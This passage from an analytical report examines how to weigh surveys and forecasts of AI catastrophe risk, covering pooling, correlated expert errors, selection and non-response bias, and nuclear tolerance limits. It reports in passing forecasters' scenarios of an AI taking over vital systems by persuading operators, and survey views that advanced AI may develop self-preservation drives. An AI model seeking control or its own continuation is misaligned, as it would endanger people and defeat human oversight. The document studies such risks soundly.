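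A regulator given a set of probabilities still has to judge, at least implicitly, whether the concerned experts deserve enough weight to justify an expensive safeguard. Reporting the set leaves that judgement to an official who must answer for it, while a pooling rule hides it in a formula. Morgan rejects the argument that policymakers need a single representation of an uncertain quantity. But a set as wide as 0.01% to 99% supports almost any policy, so somebody still has to decide whose estimates to include.

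Morgan also doubts that experts can predict everything they know a lot about. He says that the more an outcome depends on how people and societies behave, the more we should question whether anyone has predictive expertise. AI catastrophe depends partly on what companies and governments do, so this doubt applies to both sceptical and concerned experts. Yet using words instead of numbers would be worse. Morgan reports in his talk that, among members of a US government science board, the lowest probability they would call "likely" varied across four orders of magnitude.

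### Whether experts should move toward each other

So far, the experts have kept their own estimates while someone else combined them. Philosophers have debated whether epistemic peers, people who are equally well informed and equally good at judging a question, should change their estimates when they disagree.

In David Christensen's best-known example, two friends who are equally good at mental arithmetic each work out their share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. Neither has any reason to think the other is more likely to have made a mistake, so both should become much less confident. Adam Elga generalised this in 2007 as the equal weight view, which holds that if you thought your peer was as likely to be right as you were before hearing the answers, learning that you disagree shouldn't change that.

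Thomas Kelly objects that splitting the difference leaves out the original evidence. Suppose the evidence supports 20%, and one person correctly arrives at that figure while an equally able colleague misreads the evidence and arrives at 80%. If both move to 50%, the one who reasoned well has given up the right answer because the other made a mistake. Kelly accepts that a peer's disagreement is evidence, but thinks it should count alongside the evidence they were both judging. This is hard to apply in practice because the person who misread the evidence also feels sure of having read it correctly.

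Elga observed that people who disagree about one large question often disagree about many related ones, and so may reasonably not regard each other as peers. This is true of the two sides on AI, and each can list what it considers the other's errors. Christensen would reply that you can't use the disputed reasoning to discount your opponent's view, and that you need an independent reason, such as a poor record or less time spent on the subject. The sceptics in the collaboration spent more hours on it than the concerned participants did, and forecasting records so far don't favour either camp. By Christensen's standard, both groups probably changed their estimates too little during their eight weeks of argument.

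But "meet in the middle" could mean any of several pooling rules, and the equal weight view doesn't specify which. If the two meet at 10%, the concerned person has halved their estimate while the sceptic has multiplied theirs by more than 80, whereas at 1.7% both have moved their odds by the same factor, about 14.

If all experts deferred to others' views before publishing, their estimates would bunch together, and a government could mistake that deference for independent agreement. Hinton avoided this problem in 2024 by giving both his own impression and the lower figure he reached after considering other people's views. Surveys could ask every respondent for both numbers, and analysts could then pool the respondents' own impressions without counting the same opinions twice.

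## Shared assumptions among people who estimate AI risk

Asking experts for the estimates they made before hearing anyone else's removes one source of false agreement, but it doesn't correct for premises they absorbed years earlier from the same books and colleagues.

Suppose a hundred sailors estimate how long a crossing will take. They disagree about the winds, so their answers run from 3 to 40 days, but they all use the same chart, which shows the sea at half its true width. With a correct chart, their answers would have run from 6 to 80 days. A crossing of 60 days would therefore surprise all of them, even though their answers differed by more than a factor of ten. Nobody could find the mistake by comparing the answers, because the chart halves every answer and leaves the ratios between them unchanged.

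Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe range from below 0.01% to 99%, but people at both ends could be relying on the same false premise. If they are, their estimates are all too high or all too low, compared with what each person would estimate without it.

### How many opinions a hundred experts are worth

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of experts whose errors are related is worth a smaller number of independent experts. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, give the formula for that smaller number:

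n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of experts and r is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The formula comes from splitting each expert's error into a part that everyone shares and a private part. The shared part accounts for a fraction r of the variance (the average squared error). Averaging n experts divides the private variance by n, because private errors tend to cancel, but leaves the shared variance unchanged. The variance of the group's average is therefore r + (1 − r)/n times that of one expert, and the formula is the reciprocal of this factor.

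| Number of experts | Worth if r = 0.1 | Worth if r = 0.3 | Worth if r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

If the correlation between any two experts' errors is r = 0.3, the average of 100 experts' estimates is about as reliable as the average of 3.3 independent ones, and adding 900 more experts barely improves it. The equivalent number of independent experts never exceeds 1/r, however large the group.

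The limit works like a common-cause failure in engineering. In the invented plant's backup cooling, two pumps each failed to start one time in ten, and a valve they shared stuck one time in 50. Without the careless maintenance worker, the system fails about 3% of the time with two pumps, 2.1% with three and 2% with ten. To get below 2%, the owner has to deal with the valve.

A panel can reduce its shared error by adding experts whose errors have different sources. Ten experts with an average correlation of r = 0.1 are more informative than a thousand at r = 0.3. Hogarth, cited by Broomell and Budescu, found that adding experts who lower the group's average correlation helps more than adding the most accurate individuals. A panel of 20 AI safety researchers might gain more from one specialist in industrial accidents than from 20 more safety researchers, provided the specialist learned enough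 about AI to have a useful opinion.

The formula treats every pair of experts as equally correlated, which is unlikely when experts fall into camps. If errors in the 2023 adversarial collaboration correlated at 0.5 within each group of 11 and not at all between the groups, each group would be equivalent to 1.8 independent people, and all 22 participants to 3.7.

Nobody knows r for AI catastrophe, because measuring it takes many questions with known answers. Broomell and Budescu list correlations between experts of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. In one study, 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast the magazine's yearly advertising sales from the same five pieces of information, and their forecasts correlated at 0.60 on average. But good forecasters' answers also correlate because they all follow the truth,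 so the correlation between forecasts can be much higher than the correlation between errors, which is what the formula uses. The evidence for AI is only indirect, such as the tournament in which experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on all four AI questions.

A reader can't work out r, the correlation between people's errors, from the spread of a single list of estimates. Estimates differ only because of the errors people don't share, so the standard deviation of the estimates is √(1 − r) times the standard deviation of one person's full error. That ratio is 84% at r = 0.3 and 45% at r = 0.8.

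### Premises that many estimators share

Much of the debate assumes that catastrophe would come through one AI system, or many copies of one, far more capable than people. The concerned side relies on this assumption most often, but sceptics mostly argue within it too. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe the reasons that forecasters wrote down in the 2022 tournament, including three that involve AI with superhuman powers. In one, an AI takes over vital systems by persuading the people who run them. In another, an AI cools the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and kills everyone by accident. In the third, a more reassuring forecaster suggests that AI might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone.

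This premise could be false in two ways. If disasters can also come from weaker systems or from people misusing them, estimates that left those routes out are too low. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) lists attacks on transport, coordinated failures of power grids, newly designed germs, and loss of control over weapons, including nuclear ones. Such routes would probably raise estimates of mass death more than estimates of extinction, since a failed grid is unlikely to kill everyone. If instead nobody ever builds a vastly superhuman system, the high estimates should be much lower.

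The people who expect danger soonest also tend to assume that present training methods, refined and applied at larger scale, will produce a dangerous system. If someone puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, there is little time for a different method to appear. The AI Futures Project's scenario for 2027 relied on rapid progress from existing techniques. If the assumption is false, estimates for the next ten years should drop sharply, but estimates for 2100 should drop much less because researchers would have decades to find another method. The estimates for 2100 might even rise, since safety researchers have mostly studied current systems and some of what they have learned might not carry over.

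Sceptics were somewhat anchored on the view that the world usually changes slowly. If AI is an exception, their estimates are too low, especially for early dates. The concerned group started from the view that a more intelligent species tends to drive others extinct. If AI systems are too unlike an evolved species for that comparison to hold, the group's estimates should be lower. Pooling the two groups' estimates would offset one error with the other, but the errors would cancel out only by luck.

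The fourth premise is that safety effort stays roughly as it is. Some questions state this explicitly. Saeri and colleagues, for example, asked their experts what would happen if organisations and governments carried on as they were. Most surveys leave future effort unspecified, so each respondent has to guess it. Growing attention to AI risk led three concerned participants in the 2023 collaboration to lower their estimates, so they had probably assumed that little would change. Sceptics relied on this premise less, because they already expected society to respond. The estimates are too high if governments and companies do much more than estimators assumed, and too low if competition leads companies to cut their safety work.

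A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that AI risk has no clear baseline without safety effort. An analyst can calculate the risk from asteroids if people do nothing, then estimate how much a deflection programme would help. But people make AI, so there is no risk without human activity. Companies also work on controlling their systems anyway, because customers want products that follow instructions. Two people who both estimate a 10% risk of AI catastrophe may therefore be assuming quite different amounts of safety work.

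### Signs of dependence

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, argue that overlapping groups have merged into one community with shared values and methods. The community is based on effective altruism (a movement to find the most effective ways of doing good), longtermism (the view that the far future matters greatly) and the study of existential risk. They examine how it forms its beliefs through web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They describe a hypothetical student who reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in a campus group, follows the forums, and then joins an AI company. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* similarly describes researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia.

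The same institutions recur in the research on AI risk. Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy when he wrote his six-step argument, and Open Philanthropy also funded the 2023 adversarial collaboration. According to Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the concerned participants were referred by Open Philanthropy staff and the wider effective altruism movement.

This is good evidence that many concerned estimators rely on the same sources, but it doesn't measure how far they make the same errors. Members of the community give very different probabilities. Geologists also read the same textbooks, and that doesn't make their shared beliefs about faults false. Shared reading is a reason to give the estimators' agreement less weight. This applies mainly to the concerned side, and most of the thousands of researchers in the AI Impacts surveys have no known tie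 to that community.

Both groups in the 2023 collaboration also treated a change of mind among their peers as a strong crux. Participants may defer to people in their social or intellectual circle, or they may infer that people whose reasoning they trust changed their minds because of surprising new information. Rosenberg and colleagues consider the second explanation more likely but could not separate the two. In practice, both make participants' estimates depend on one another. If one respected researcher moves from 5% to 20% and ten admirers follow, a survey records eleven changes of mind, though only one person has looked at the new evidence.

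Published figures may create further dependence. The 2022 tournament paid participants for predicting one another's forecasts, a form of reciprocal scoring. This method is meant for questions that will take too long to settle, on the theory that careful people who can't confer will each do best by aiming at the truth. It worked about as well as ordinary scoring when researchers tried it on the effects of Covid-19 policies. But Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the tournament's medians are now public. Someone who has to guess what other superforecasters will say about extinction by 2100 can start from 0.38% and adjust it slightly. Estimates could then converge without anyone learning more about AI. Lorenz and colleagues, cited in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), found that social influence made people's estimates converge without making them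 more accurate.

The evidence for anchoring so far is mixed. Superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 barely changed between 2022 and 2026. This is consistent with anchoring, but also with forecasters simply not changing their minds. Their estimate for 2030 and the experts' estimate for 2100 both changed a great deal, so any anchoring was weak. Organisers could easily test for it by showing the earlier medians to a random half of the next panel.

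AI models may become another shared source of estimates. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of different AI forecasting models correlate at 0.77. By the formula above, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones (the paper's own figure is 1.3). Human forecasters are still much more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.084 against 0.161 for the best model, but according to the paper, they may become less independent as they use AI tools. Hundreds of models already give answers near 10% when asked about extinction, so survey respondents who first consulted a chatbot would tend to start from the same number.

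### Whether the spread has room to be wider

It may seem pointless to worry that a range from below 0.01% to 99% is too narrow, since a probability can't go below 0 or above 100%. In percentage points there is indeed almost no room left. But a shared error can move most of the people inside the range without visibly changing its ends. Take a false premise that makes everyone's odds ten times too low:

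| Estimate with the false premise | Estimate without it |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 0.12% | 1.2% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 99% | 99.9% |

The range still runs from about zero to about 100%, but the median has risen from 5% to 34%, and a government that relied on the original median would have been badly misled. The full range contains the better figure, but it also contains almost every other figure, so it is little help to anyone making a decision. An error in the other direction would do as much damage, lowering the median from 5% to about 0.5%.

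The scale's limits also apply only to the outcome in the question. An estimate of extinction by 2100 does not cover a disaster that kills a billion people, or one that leaves everybody alive but miserable. In the 2023 collaboration, asking about more kinds of harm over a thousand years raised the sceptics' estimate far more than eight weeks of argument did.

### Disasters nobody has listed

Organisers can ask about a billion deaths or widespread misery because people have already imagined these outcomes. Carpenter and colleagues divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that nobody has imagined. In most fields the last group is small. A new drug may damage the liver, for example, but doctors know what liver damage looks like and mainly need to learn how often the drug will cause it. With advanced AI, they argue,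 analysts don't yet know which catastrophes to list, and they can't give a probability to one they haven't listed. Carpenter and colleagues also warn of what Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that nothing can be worse than the worst event so far.

Carpenter and colleagues borrow their remedy from an American programme for terrorism insurance. The government sends insurers a detailed account of a hypothetical attack and asks what it would cost them. In one account, a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at eleven on a Tuesday morning, with a light wind from the southwest. For AI, one team would write scenarios in similar detail. Insurers or other risk analysts, working independently of that team, would then estimate how likely each scenario is and how much damage it would do. The organisers would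 publish the results and repeat the process, so that each round covered some disasters no one had imagined before. The researchers' mathematical model suggests that, under reasonable assumptions, this procedure gives better estimates than relying on past events alone.

The procedure can't show how many disasters remain unimagined, so nobody would know when to stop. Detailed stories may also distort judgement. Carpenter and colleagues expect them to restrain excessive pessimism, because analysts have to put a number on each specific chain of events. There is some reason to doubt this, since AI Impacts received higher answers when its question named a cause of extinction.

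That result also bears on how far existing estimates allow for unexpected routes to catastrophe. A general question about extinction from AI covers every route, including those nobody has thought of, so a respondent who allowed for unknown routes has no reason to raise their answer when someone describes a new one. But if naming a cause raises people's answers, many of them are probably judging by the routes that come to mind. Their estimates then omit other routes, each of which would raise the total.

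If everyone writing the scenarios came from one community, they would probably keep describing a single superhuman system taking control, and the list would grow longer without adding many new kinds of failure. Power-grid operators, epidemiologists and military planners would know less about AI, but they would be more likely to think of failures that the others had missed.

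## Whether people who estimate AI risk were already worried

A panel could include epidemiologists and grid operators and still consist mostly of people who joined because they were already afraid of AI. This self-selection biases the group's estimates upward, and widening each person's uncertainty range doesn't correct the bias.

Suppose nine equally able people spend a month on the arguments and reach estimates of 1%, 2% and so on up to 9%, which average 5%. The three most worried make AI risk their career, and the other six return to their previous work. A later survey of specialists would average 8%, although nobody reasoned badly. If each specialist doubled the width of their range, its middle would not change, and the mean would probably move even further from 5%. If the three least worried people had instead taken jobs building AI, a survey of builders would average 2%. To correct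 either survey, an analyst has to move the estimate, which requires knowing which way selection pushed it and roughly how far.

The specialists may still be right, since someone who enters a field out of fear can be excellent at it. But their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if people had been assigned to the subject at random.

### Reasons to expect inflated estimates

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that selection inflates published risk estimates. People become AI researchers partly because they believe AI can change the world, and their colleagues reinforce that belief. Anyone who expects such a powerful technology can reasonably fear it will go badly. Within the AI safety community, they write, claiming a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment. They also think worry about AI draws people into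 forecasting, because the forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism.

The claim about forecasters fits the evidence worst. Superforecasters gave much lower figures than AI experts in the 2022 tournament. They are chosen for their accuracy, so the selection doesn't favor people who worry about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves would trust the forecasters' figures over the experts' if they had to trust either.

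*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. This could push risk estimates up or down. Such optimists expect powerful AI sooner, which raises the risk by any given date, but they may also expect their colleagues to solve the safety problems. Many researchers are both very hopeful and seriously worried. In the 2023 survey by AI Impacts, 68% thought human-level AI was more likely to turn out well than badly, and nearly half of them still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction.

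Narayanan and Kapoor mention in a footnote that there are also reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, but they set those reasons aside. They argue that people who want governments to restrict AI must justify their numbers, so only overestimates matter. That may be a fair rule for a debate about legislation, but anyone who wants to know the probability needs to consider both kinds of error.

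### Reasons to expect deflated estimates

People who build AI may be more likely to think it is safe, because anyone who sees a 40% chance that it will kill everyone has a strong reason to find other work. If nine people on a team of ten say 2% and one says 40%, the average is 5.8%. If the worried person resigns, the average drops to 2%, though nobody has changed their mind. Greg Kestin and Nate Soares, in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, also suggest that career selection could lower AI researchers' estimates.

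Some worried employees do resign. The L.A. Times reported that Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the two companies of racing to build systems they couldn't fully control. But he also said that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly agreed that they believe it could kill all humans. So not all the worried employees have left. Hubinger's job, however, is to make AI systems safe, and companies fill that job with people who think the danger is real. His estimate is therefore weak evidence of what the engineers who train or sell the models believe.

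Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and the biggest AI companies. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that progress would become explosive. One would expect the reverse if companies kept only researchers who weren't worried about AI. However, people who agree to an interview about runaway AI are not a random sample, and a researcher can doubt explosive growth without giving catastrophe a low probability.

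The large surveys may miss these people. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading companies are probably under-represented in the latest AI Impacts survey, because it finds respondents through published papers and those companies publish less and less.

### Who gains from a high or a low number

The organisations that assessed reactors and the Space Shuttle usually had an interest in a low risk estimate, so a sceptical reader could at least guess in which direction that interest might have biased the result.

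The likely direction of bias in an estimate of AI risk depends on who gives it. A low number helps a company keep regulators away, and Huang's 0% suits a firm that sells the chips. But a high number makes the product look powerful, and it may encourage rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Campaigners raise money more easily when the danger looks large. Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns against building superintelligence, and co-wrote a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so giving a low estimate would embarrass him. AI Impacts says it has little reason to please its funders because money for its surveys has been easy to find. That answers the concern that it slants results for money, but people who pay for surveys about AI risk presumably already think the subject matters.

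We therefore can't infer from the interests of people who estimate AI risk whether their estimates are generally too high or too low, although we roughly can for the engineers. Interests can still help us judge individual estimates. Rocketdyne's engineers would have been more believable if they had reported a higher failure rate for their own engine than outsiders did. Similarly, Hubinger's estimate gains some credibility because it reflects badly on what his employer makes, and loses some because it makes his own job look more important.

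### A survey of 111 experts

Field surveyed experts to find out what separates those who are worried about AI from those who aren't. He emailed 1,090 people, and 111 (about 10%) replied. Most of those he contacted had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, some LinkedIn contacts, and participants in the Cambridge fellowship where he was doing the research. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from that fellowship. Respondents rated how well they knew eight technical concepts, then said how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

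Their answers fell into two clusters. Those who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn off an AI that misbehaved, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. Those who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

About 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since someone who puts the risk at 0.5% might think it deserves researchers' attention and also think that Hinton exaggerates it. The 78% figure therefore shows very little about how high anyone's estimate is.

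The least concerned people were the least familiar with AI safety ideas such as instrumental convergence and scalable oversight. Instrumental convergence is the theory that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Scalable oversight means methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew scalable oversight well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

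The relationship is weak, however. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in answers. A handful of safety researchers also affect the result. Field's averages for them are all exact sevenths, so they appear to come from seven people. Their average on the off-switch statement is so low that none of the seven can have agreed with it. If all seven knew scalable oversight well, removing them would raise the 15% to about 22%. That would leave fewer than 20 people who knew scalable oversight well, and luck could plausibly explain the rest of the gap.

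### Whether knowledge causes worry or worry causes reading

Reading about AI safety may make people worried, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about it. Safety researchers, for example, have to know the field's vocabulary and probably took the job because they were worried about the danger. People who know the vocabulary of astrology are surely more likely to believe in it, but this is not evidence that sceptics need to study it more.

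The same survey could support the reverse explanation. Concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with machine-learning and engineering concepts than the others, so a sceptic could say that people worry because they don't know how the systems work. Both explanations infer a cause from a correlation. Respondents could also hold an idea without knowing its name. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the term, yet 51% expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation.

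Field's survey included an experiment that could have helped. Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading one of four short texts, assigned at random. In one, Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, set out the fear that AI systems will pursue the wrong goals. Another was Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of the near future, and a third was Bill Joy's older warning about new technologies. The fourth, a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction, served as the comparison.

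Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to distinguish from chance, and the alarming texts had about the same effect as the magazine article. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, or about 22 per text. With groups this small, a simple comparison of the ratings after reading would reliably detect only a difference of nearly a full point on the five-point scale. Comparing each person's answers before and after reading is somewhat more sensitive, but it could still miss a modest effect.

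The experiment therefore doesn't support the idea that sceptics would worry if they knew more. It doesn't refute it either, because five minutes of reading is a poor substitute for years in a field. Some of the written comments seem to come from people who understood the argument and disagreed with it. One respondent objected that the text extrapolated naively from a trend, and said that by the same logic transistors would eventually be smaller than the smallest length in physics.

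### An evening at Harvard

The March 2026 event at Harvard, whose audience began with an average estimate of 50.5%, is a better test of persuasion because it lasted about an hour. Soares gave a short talk, Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people came, and 89 answered the survey both before and after.

The audience's high estimates seem to have had much more to do with who attended than with the talk itself. The average estimate rose by about 6 points during the evening, to 56.9%, but it had started 34 points above the average in the 2023 survey of researchers. Selection doesn't explain all of that gap, but answers to another question also suggest that the audience was already unusually worried. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of the 273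 Harvard undergraduates who answered an identically worded question in 2024.

Unlike in Field's survey, people who already knew the subject well did not start with higher estimates than newcomers. The most likely reason is that newcomers who choose to attend an evening talk with that title are more worried than most newcomers. A sample of attendees can therefore hide a link between knowledge and worry that exists in the wider population.

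The newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the topic, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered theirs. By the end, people who knew less about the subject gave higher estimates than people who knew more. So hearing the case for the first time can raise concern, at least in people inclined to listen, but more knowledge doesn't keep raising it.

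Kestin and Soares's study had no comparison group and did not check whether the changes lasted. Forty people answered the first survey but not the second, and they may have been less impressed than those who stayed. Those who stayed may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, who co-wrote the study. A good sceptical speaker might have lowered the same newcomers' estimates by as much as this one raised them. The concerned and sceptical groups in the 2023 collaboration barely changed their estimates in eight weeks of argument, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's suspicion that forecasts depend heavily on people's existing opinions.

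### Who answers the large surveys

The AI Impacts surveys have grown, but a smaller proportion of researchers now reply. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents for 2016. The response rate was 21% that year, 15% in 2023 and 10% in the survey of December 2024. Surveys with reassuring results also have low response rates. The study of more than 4,000 researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern is almost certainly one that AI Impacts criticises for a response rate of 4%.

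The survey organisers have checked whether people who reply differ from those who don't. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the 2016 survey, compared respondents with 399 randomly chosen non-respondents and found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) covered a separate 2019 survey with a 20% response rate, and found that respondents were less cited and more likely to work at universities. These checks are useful but indirect, because researchers of the same age and rank can hold opposite views on extinction.

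The invitation to the 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* described the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, but extinction didn't come up until the third page, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. In a trial, people offered $50 replied substantially more often than people offered nothing, so the organisers offered $50 to everyone. Payment should make the sample depend less on people's opinions about AI, since it also attracts people who don't care about the subject.

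Women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia also replied less often and gave higher probabilities of extinction, so their underrepresentation made the survey's estimates slightly too low.

The most direct check looked at people who said they had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents, so the median can't be due to campaigners. But the check can't account for researchers who declined the survey because they find the subject silly, since they are in neither group. AI Impacts mentions a tiny informal poll in which perhaps a tenth of non-respondents had declined because of their opinions. If that held for the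 2024 survey, and all of those people would have answered close to zero, the share of researchers who give at least 10% would fall from 51% to about 46%, which would hardly change the general picture.

The answers on policy are also evidence that the sample was not full of alarmed people. According to Portfolio, 34% of respondents in the 2024 survey said they would be most optimistic if AI developed faster over the next five years, and 34% preferred slower development.

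An older survey shows more reason for concern. In 2012 and 2013 Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked four groups about the long-run effect of AI that could do most human jobs, if it were ever built:

| Group | Replied | Average chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Attendees of two Oxford conferences on general AI | 65% | 24% |
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI | 49% | 18% |
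| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29% | 8% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 10% | 6% |

The more willing a group was to answer, the more worried it was. The groups differed in many ways, so this doesn't prove that individuals who replied were more worried than those who didn't. The two groups most willing to answer had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted, and one of them consisted largely of people trying to build general AI.

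Müller and Bostrom then picked 28 people who hadn't replied and pressed them by personal email, which few later surveys have done. The three who answered all expected human-level AI earlier than their group's average, which gave no support to the idea that non-respondents thought it was further off. But the researchers compared only the dates, not the answers about catastrophe, and the other 25 still didn't answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, let them quote his refusal, in which he called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time".

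### How far the missing answers could change the result

If 10% of a group reply and 78% of those agree with a statement, as in Field's survey, then 7.8% of the whole group are known to agree. Without further assumptions, the true share could be anywhere from 7.8%, if everyone who didn't reply disagrees, to 97.8%, if they all agree. That range is as wide as the share who didn't reply, so writing to ten times as many people and getting the same response rate would not narrow it.

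Those limits are extreme, because nobody expects all the silent people to think alike. It helps to ask how much more willing to reply the concerned would have to be. If they are k times as likely to reply as everyone else, and a share s of the replies are concerned, then the true share is

s / (s + k(1 − s))

| How likely concerned people are to reply, compared with others | True share if 78% of replies agree (Field) | True share if 51% of replies give at least 10% (AI Impacts, 2024) |
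|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds as likely | 84% | 61% |
| Equally likely | 78% | 51% |
| 1.5 times | 70% | 41% |
| Twice | 64% | 34% |
| 3 times | 54% | 26% |

Readers argued about the value of k when AI Impacts announced its 2023 results on the Effective Altruism Forum. One critic thought a 15% response rate made the results nearly worthless, and pointed out that leading medical journals ask for at least 60%. Another reader replied that a k of 3 was implausible, because the invitation didn't mention risk and even the largest differences between demographic groups, such as academia and industry, were only a factor of about 1.5. That seems right for a vague invitation, but it would be a poor guide to Field's survey, for which he wrote to fellows on a safety programme, or to an event like the one at Harvard. Even if k were 3, about a quarter of AI researchers would still give at least a 10% chance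 of extinction or something comparable. Non-response could make the profession look about twice as worried as it is, but it is very unlikely to explain all of the worry.

### Designs that would settle the direction

A smaller survey with a much higher response rate would be more informative than another large one. The critic on the forum suggested drawing a random sample and paying each person $100. A member of the survey team answered that they had tried $100 the year before and that, if anything, fewer people had replied. Larger payments, phone calls or short interviews might work better. If researchers picked 500 names at random and persuaded 350 to answer, the sampling error would be about 5 percentage points either way. The unknown views of the other 30% would leave a range of possible results 30 points wide, instead of 90. Paying the 350 people $400 each would cost $140,000, about the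 same as paying $50 to all 2,778 people who answered in 2023.

Even a survey that every AI researcher answered would describe only people who had chosen to become AI researchers. To measure the effect of that choice, researchers would have to ask students for their estimates before they specialise, then follow them for several years. If those who later join safety groups already gave high estimates as students, selection explains their worry. If their estimates rose only after they joined, the work or their colleagues changed their minds. The same records would show whether students who go on to build AI were already less worried than their classmates.

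AI safety fellowships could provide a cleaner experiment. When a programme has more good applicants than places, the organisers could choose among the finalists by lottery, then survey both those admitted and those rejected before the programme and a year after it. The two groups would start out equally worried, apart from chance, so any later difference would come from the fellowship. If the fellows' median estimate rose from 5% to 15% while the rejected applicants' stayed at 5%, the organisers would know that the programme raises estimates. They would still have to examine what it teaches to find out whether the fellows had learned something true or adopted the opinions of the people around them. A similar trial could randomly give newcomers the best case for worry, the best case against it, or something unrelated.

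## Comparing AI risk estimates with tolerance limits

Even a perfect survey of AI researchers would give a government only a probability of catastrophe, and officials would still need a standard for judging whether it was too high. Regulators of dangerous industries use tolerance limits for this. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) publishes its limits and explains how its inspectors use them, so anyone can compare estimates of extinction from AI with them.

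### The British limits

ONR uses two thresholds to classify risks. Risks above the upper threshold are unacceptable, while those below the lower one are broadly acceptable, and inspectors generally don't press for further reductions. Risks between the two are tolerable, which is different from acceptable. In ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), tolerating a risk means being willing to live with it for certain benefits, while trusting that someone controls it and will reduce it when they can.

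ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a handbook for inspectors, gives these lines for accidents:

| Risk | Unacceptable above | Broadly acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| One person's risk of dying | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 1 million a year |
| An accident at the site that kills 100 or more people, at once or eventually | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 10 million a year |

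This edition is a draft. ONR expects to publish the final version in December 2026 (ONR, *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles*, 2026).

The figures in the first row limit the yearly risk to any one person. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) mistakenly quotes them as limits "per plant-year", which would cap how often a plant may have a fatal accident. If a plant has an accident every 1,000 years that kills 1% of its neighbours, each neighbour's risk is 1 in 100,000 a year. That is tolerable, although the accident happens ten times as often as a per-plant limit would allow.

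Most of these lines have no legal force. The law requires operators to reduce every risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", so they can refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. No court or formula defines "grossly". For high risks ONR starts from a factor of 10, a figure suggested at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor. With that factor, an operator would have to spend up to £10 million to prevent harm valued at £1 million.

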